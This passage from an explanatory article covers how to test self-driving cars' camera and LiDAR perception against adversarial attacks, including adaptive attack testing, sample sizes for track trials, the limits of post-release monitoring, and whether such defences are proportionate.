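|---|---|---|
| Each channel finds nearby obstacles without the other | Miss rates by distance and object type, with the other sensor's data removed | Frequent misses within stopping distance |
| The channels rarely miss the same obstacle | A count of joint misses over the same encounters | More joint misses than the safety case allows |
| A false input to one sensor can't hide an obstacle | Tests of all four pairings of plain and altered inputs | The car misses an object when only one input is false |
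| The system resists attackers who adapt | New attacks on the finished system, against each sensor and against both | Success keeps rising as testers spend more effort |
| The complete car avoids a collision | Repeated approaches to adversarial objects and to plain controls | Late braking or a collision with the adversarial object |
| The manufacturer will notice new attacks | Staged attacks that the monitoring team doesn't know about | The team fails to report them |

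The adaptive tests should give outsiders full access to the finished system. Most real attackers will know less, but a model's weights can leak and a car may stay on the road for over a decade. Testers should report the best attack they found and how much work it took. Stopping a test early can understate the risk. In one simulated attack on two detectors, the joint success rate rose from 37% after 200 queries to 64% after 800.

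Testing the complete car matters because a detector's score doesn't reliably predict what the car will do. These tests can be fairly small because testers, like attackers, can choose the encounter. If a car stops safely in all of 59 approaches to a soft replica, testers can be 95% confident that it would stop safely in at least 95% of approaches to that object under the same conditions. To show with the same confidence that it would stop safely in at least 99%, they need 299 approaches, all ending in a safe stop. That would take a few days on a test track, but the result covers only that object, so testers would need to repeat the tests with others.

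Monitoring after release may not reveal a successful attack. The European Commission has studied indicators that could warn of danger before a crash, in work summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In tests on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, one of them, time to collision, separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a car can't calculate the time to collision with an object it hasn't detected. If an attack hides a pedestrian from every channel, the car's own indicators may show no danger.

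Some clues would remain. Several cars might record a LiDAR detection without a matching camera detection at the same spot, or a passenger might report a near miss that the car did not log. Investigators could then rerun the raw sensor data through a different detector, which might find what the original missed. This works only if the car saves images and point clouds from before the event, and if someone has the authority to keep cars away from the location during the investigation.

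### Cheaper ways to sabotage a car

One objection is that few people would bother with these attacks when simpler ones exist. Someone could hurt a passenger by dropping a brick from a bridge, or stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it. Adversarial objects take skill to design and often fail on unfamiliar cars. In the test of published sign attacks on commercial cars, the success rate was 6.67%.

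There is a good argument against spending heavily on defenses against exotic attacks while ordinary driving still causes most of the harm. UNECE requires "proportionate" mitigations, and a manufacturer could reasonably give a coordinated laser attack on both sensors a much lower priority than pedestrian detection at night. It could also decide that some attacks are no worse than a brick thrown at a car and accept the risk, as makers of ordinary cars do.

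An adversarial attack differs from a brick in two ways. Once someone has designed a working pattern, other people can copy it without understanding it, and it may work on thousands of cars with the same software. An attack can also look like an ordinary perception failure, so the attacker has less reason to fear getting caught, and the manufacturer may not learn that it needs to change anything.

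The objection also doesn't justify multiplying the two sensors' miss rates. Even if nobody ever attacks the car, a claim that both sensors miss only 0.01% of obstacles is unsupported unless someone has counted the obstacles that both miss. A company with both sensors already collects the ordinary driving data needed for this count, so it is the cheapest change on the list and should come first.
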